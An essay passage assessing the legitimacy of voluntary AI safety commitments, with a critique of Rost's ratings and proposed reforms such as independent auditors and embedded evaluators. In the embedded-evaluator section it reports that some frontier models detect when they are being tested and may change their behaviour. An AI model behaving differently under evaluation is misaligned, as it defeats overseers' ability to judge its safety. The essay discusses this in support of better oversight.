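In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) argued that judging legitimacy by demands and results leaves out what happens between them. She called the missing part throughput legitimacy. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) gives five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

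The White House commitments and the Accord have some input legitimacy because elected presidents backed them, but no legislature voted on either text. Their throughput legitimacy is poor because the public saw no drafts and had no formal chance to comment. The EU Code did much better on procedure, since outsiders could read and comment on its drafts.

Scharpf concluded that the EU had to rely mainly on output legitimacy, which comes from results, because Europeans lacked the shared political identity needed for stronger democratic input. A defender of the Seoul commitments could similarly argue that there is no world electorate to consult about AI, so people should judge the commitments by whether they make AI safer.

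This argument needs evidence of good results, and there isn't much. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the average company promised the White House. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because the frameworks are new, public information is scarce, and standardized external audits are lacking. A year without a catastrophe wouldn't prove much either, because companies with weak safeguards may have been lucky.

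Schmidt doesn't think governments have to trade one kind of legitimacy for another. If a company published its audit, for example, voters would be better able to decide whether they wanted a law, and the company would have more reason to fix its faults. Better procedure would then improve both participation and results. But secrecy can damage all three. When people can't see an agreement, they can't debate it or judge whether it works.

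### Promises that cross borders

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which are far more formal than an AI summit. Their standard is still useful for judging the Seoul commitments, which affect people in countries that had no part in them.

In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions," Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane reject the idea that an international institution is legitimate simply because states agreed to it. Some governments violate their own citizens' rights, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Buchanan and Keohane give much more weight to the continuing consent of democratic states, and presume that an institution without it is illegitimate.

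But they don't think democratic consent is enough. A weak state may sign because it would suffer too much by staying out, and officials make many decisions that voters never consider. Democracies also answer to their own citizens, so their consent does little for the foreigners their decisions affect. Giving everyone in the world an equal vote would deal with this in principle, but no existing institutions could do it.

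Buchanan and Keohane propose three tests of an institution's legitimacy. It shouldn't persist in serious injustices, especially violations of basic human rights. It should provide benefits that people couldn't get from a better, feasible alternative. And its conduct should broadly match its own procedures and goals. Failing one test doesn't automatically make an institution illegitimate, but its claim to legitimacy gets stronger as it meets more of them.

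The Seoul commitments pass the test on injustice fairly easily, because asking companies to publish safety frameworks doesn't violate anyone's rights. They also did well on comparative benefit in May 2024, when no law in force required such frameworks. The EU and California now require them, so the commitments add less than they did and are useful mostly for companies those laws don't cover.

The commitments' record is weakest on whether signatories act in line with the stated goals. Eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework for severe risks ten months after the deadline, and several leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause. The other twelve had published one, so the record is not bad enough to call the whole exercise a pretense.

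Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution works. Buchanan and Keohane therefore suggest asking whether it gives outsiders the information they would need to judge, and presuming it illegitimate if it persistently refuses. This test favors UK AISI, which still publishes results. The Accord could fail the test if the companies keep every audit private, but they haven't yet had time to establish a pattern.

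They also warn that an institution can be highly accountable to the wrong people, and they want outsiders to be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who is owed an explanation. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally answered to its largest donors, which doesn't ensure that it considers the poor countries its rules affect. Under the Seoul text, each company decides how outsiders take part, so a government that wanted a larger role would have no forum in which to argue for one.

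Critics can fairly demand only so much of these commitments. Buchanan and Keohane use "duty dumping" to mean assuming that an institution must solve a problem just because it has the resources. The Seoul commitments do nothing to give poor countries cheap access to AI. That may be a good cause, but failing to pursue it doesn't make a safety agreement illegitimate.

### The case for negotiated promises, and the replies

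Defenders can point out that elected presidents, Biden and Trump, led the governments that negotiated the 2023 and 2026 promises, and that voters expect a president to respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress. The promises therefore had more public authority than a policy that a company wrote alone.

But winning an election doesn't give a president the powers of a legislature. Legislators from different places and parties must vote publicly on a law, and opponents can propose changes. A president who negotiates privately can skip these steps and choose which companies to invite. That is acceptable when he asks for something that Congress could later change, but much harder to accept if he presents the result as settled national policy on AI risk. People in other countries also had no vote for either president, although the models are sold to them and used against them.

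The companies' expertise is another serious reason to negotiate, since a legislature that ignored it could easily write a useless rule. That expertise is most valuable early, before anyone has established which safeguards work.

Companies' technical expertise justifies consulting them, but not letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may know better than a legislator whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but she has no special authority to decide that strangers should accept a one in 10,000 chance that someone will. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's advice on which experts to trust, which includes checking their past accuracy and conflicts of interest. A developer's staff may be excellent experts and still have a large conflict of interest, because their employer makes money when it releases the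 model.

Legislation is also slow, and companies can replace their best models several times before a law takes effect. A promise can apply in the meantime, and officials can revise it much more easily than a statute.

An argument from urgency should hold only for a limited time. This one was strong in July 2023, but by the time of the Accord, more than three years later, California and the EU had passed laws and members of Congress had introduced detailed bills. Part of the delay was also a political choice. An administration that opposes regulation can't indefinitely cite the slowness of Congress as its reason for avoiding regulation.

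The most persuasive defense of negotiated promises is that a partial check is better than none. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. UK AISI's tests of Astra revealed dangerous behavior that one of OpenAI's own tests had missed. That made them worth doing, even though Parliament hadn't made them compulsory.

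The best reply is that a weak promise may prevent a stronger law. Wang and colleagues note that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Legislators who believe the company has acted may turn to other problems.

Whether a pledge does more good than harm depends on how likely a law would have been without it. Suppose that 100 serious incidents would occur next year without new safeguards, and that a pledge would prevent 10 of them and a law 40. If there were no pledge and Congress had a 30% chance of passing the law in time, 12 incidents would be prevented on average.

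With the pledge, the average is 10 + 30*p*, where *p* is the chance that Congress still passes the law. The pledge does net harm only if *p* falls below about 7%, so it would have to eliminate most of the law's chance of passing. But if the law had a 60% chance to begin with, the threshold would be about 47%, and a much smaller loss of interest in Congress could outweigh the pledge's benefit.

This favored the Accord when it was signed, because none of the federal bills was close to passing. It would favor a similar pledge much less if Congress were ready to legislate. A promise can also make a law more likely by showing which measures are practical, in which case the objection no longer applies. Nobody has measured whether promises make AI laws more or less likely overall.

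### A paper that finds company commitments illegitimate

In an April 2026 paper, Rost rates six ways of governing AI against criteria from political theory. Rost counts the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and individual company policies together as one of the six. The ratings, from best to worst, are "strong", "adequate", "strained" and "failing". The table shows three of the six.

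| Criterion | What Rost asks | EU AI Act | UK AISI | Company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those subject to the decisions get public reasons they could reasonably accept? | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Can an independent forum get information, demand answers and impose consequences? | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop the AI system? | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
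| Non-domination | Can affected people effectively contest decisions? | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Do decisions happen at the lowest level that can make them well? | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Can the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Rost's main objection to the company commitments is that each company defines safety, tests for it and interprets the results itself. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, for example, no outside body could demand a justification. Rost calls this "self-referential opacity" and argues that disclosure alone won't fix it, because nobody outside the company has the authority to act on what it discloses.

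That diagnosis is persuasive, but some of the ratings are less secure. The legitimacy question is whether people get acceptable public reasons, but the indicators used to score it mostly concern democratic authorization. A company that published careful reasons for every threshold could therefore fail because no legislature had authorized it to set those thresholds. Public reasons and authorization both matter, but a single score doesn't show which one is missing.

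Scoring three kinds of promise together also makes the result too sweeping. Rost rates UK AISI's legitimacy "strained" although a minister created it without legislation. The White House commitments also had the backing of an elected government, yet Rost rates them "failing" along with policies that companies wrote alone. There is a reason to rate the commitments differently from UK AISI, since a minister remains in charge of UK AISI while the companies carry out their own promises. But the White House and Seoul texts might have earned "strained" if Rost had scored them separately.

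The accountability rating has a similar problem. "No structured debate forum" is one sign of a strained arrangement and "no competent forum" is a sign of a failing one, but two careful people could easily disagree about which fits. Rost also says nobody can impose consequences for unsatisfactory performance, which is too strong for the companies covered by California's SB 53. Since January 2026, the state has been able to fine a large developer that breaks its own framework.

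The corrigibility results are the oddest. Rost's criterion is whether outsiders can correct or halt an AI system, yet Rost rates the companies above UK AISI because they can correct their own models. Rost concedes that another reviewer could reasonably rate the companies as failing too.

The paper acknowledges broader limits. Rost designed the framework, gave all 36 ratings alone and directs an organization that works on the governance of advanced AI. The most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions, so the paper can't show whether the failures come from the technology or from the lack of legal powers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did best of the six, with two "strong" ratings for its oversight of medical devices that use AI. It has legal powers and decades of experience, but most of these devices are also much simpler than a frontier model.

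The criteria are also demanding. None of the six cases got a "strong" for legitimacy, and even the EU AI Act, which an elected parliament passed, got only "strained". The company commitments still did worst overall, and correcting the problems above would probably change how badly they failed more than whether they failed.

Rost's paper predates the Accord and doesn't rate it. Under the paper's criteria, the Accord's legitimacy might count as strained, because an elected president signed it but Congress didn't authorize it. Accountability would probably still fail, since a company's own board isn't an independent forum. Contestation would hardly change, because the Accord gives affected people no way to challenge a decision.

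### What could be fixed, and at what price

Publishing the agreements would be the easiest improvement. Outsiders could then see what a company has agreed to do, which they can't with the US testing memoranda. Officials could remove details of classified tests or security measures. A company might promise less if it knew the public would see the terms, but a promise that depends on secrecy is of little value to the public.

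Publishing information also won't help unless someone uses it. Buchanan and Keohane point out that it has to be affordable, understandable and directed at people with the power and motivation to act. A 200-page document on a government website may meet none of these conditions. Congress could ask for a short yearly report comparing each promise with what the company did.

A statutory mandate would end the American center's dependence on goodwill. Congress could give the center a right to test frontier models before release, require it to publish results, and protect its director from arbitrary removal. Its authority would then come from Congress as well as the president. But the center would need many more staff than $10 million a year can pay for. Developers might also share less information informally with a body that has power over them, and companies would have more reason to try to capture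 it.

A smaller step would be to make refusals public. Rost notes that when a developer denies UK AISI access to a model, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. A duty to report each refusal within, say, 14 days would impose little burden and wouldn't force a company to hand over anything, but it would give journalists and legislators a specific decision to ask about.

Civil society groups could also have seats in the negotiations. Consumer groups, unions and organizations from countries outside the G7 would probably raise problems that neither a developer nor a security agency cares much about. This would improve participation, but it wouldn't create accountability in Bovens's sense, because the groups would have a say beforehand without judging what a company did afterward. Negotiations would also take longer, and someone would have to choose the groups. A government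 could pick friendly ones, and a group with a seat might speak for its donors more than for the people who bear the risk.

An expiry date would deal with promises that outlive their justification. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues, so they could last indefinitely if Congress did nothing. If the Accord expired after two years unless publicly renewed, the parties would have to explain what it had achieved, and Congress would have a date for deciding whether to replace it. However, the Accord could lapse during a crisis, or companies could demand weaker terms. A short automatic extension while Congress considered a bill would reduce these risks.

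Expiry dates wouldn't stop a company from weakening its own framework in the meantime. For medical devices that change after approval, the FDA has the manufacturer specify in advance which changes it may make, and a change outside those limits triggers a new review. Rost suggests adapting this approach to AI safety policies. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have updated its test questions freely, but dropping its promise to pause would have required outside review. This works only if a public body has the authority to conduct the review, and the list of permitted changes would need regular updates as models improved.

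The Accord's audits would be more credible if the companies didn't choose their auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, provides good evidence for this from another industry. Researchers randomly assigned environmental auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and checked part of their work. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors whom the factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to random assignment.

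AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and an independent board could assign qualified auditors. But few auditors are qualified, and some of them will have worked for the companies or will hope to. A company would also have to reveal trade secrets to people it hadn't picked. If the government controlled the assignments, it could send a hostile auditor to a company it disliked, so the board would need some protection from ministers as well as developers.

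Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026, are the most ambitious measure that companies have offered without a law requiring it. These outside evaluators would work inside the company instead of receiving a finished model shortly before release.

An evaluator who was on site all year could fix two serious weaknesses in current testing. Outside testers often run out of time, and they see little of training and internal use, even though the Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation. Rost also emphasizes that some frontier models can detect with up to 80% accuracy that they are being tested, and may adjust their behavior. The evaluator could watch models do ordinary work, which may help with this problem.

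The main drawback of embedding evaluators in a company is that they may become less independent. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may begin to share their assumptions and hesitate to criticize people they like. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces this problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and it limits how many years they can stay at one site. Embedded evaluators would also know valuable secrets, so the company would have a reasonable case for restricting what they could publish. Thieves or foreign governments could also target the evaluators to get those secrets.

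The nuclear inspectors work for a regulator that can shut down the plant, an advantage that a voluntary pledge can't provide. An AI company could limit its evaluators' access or end the arrangement after a critical report. The pledge would be worth much more if the evaluators worked for someone other than the company, had fixed terms and could alert a public body about a serious danger without asking the company first. If they could report only to the company, it would be better informed, but everyone else would know little more than before.

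Most of these changes would still favor people in the countries where the companies are based. A partial remedy would be to share serious findings with every government whose citizens can use the model, as the participants at Bletchley planned to do when it was safe. More recipients would mean more leaks, and the White House has said it wants to secure American systems first. But a government that received a warning could at least protect its hospitals or restrict the model in its market.
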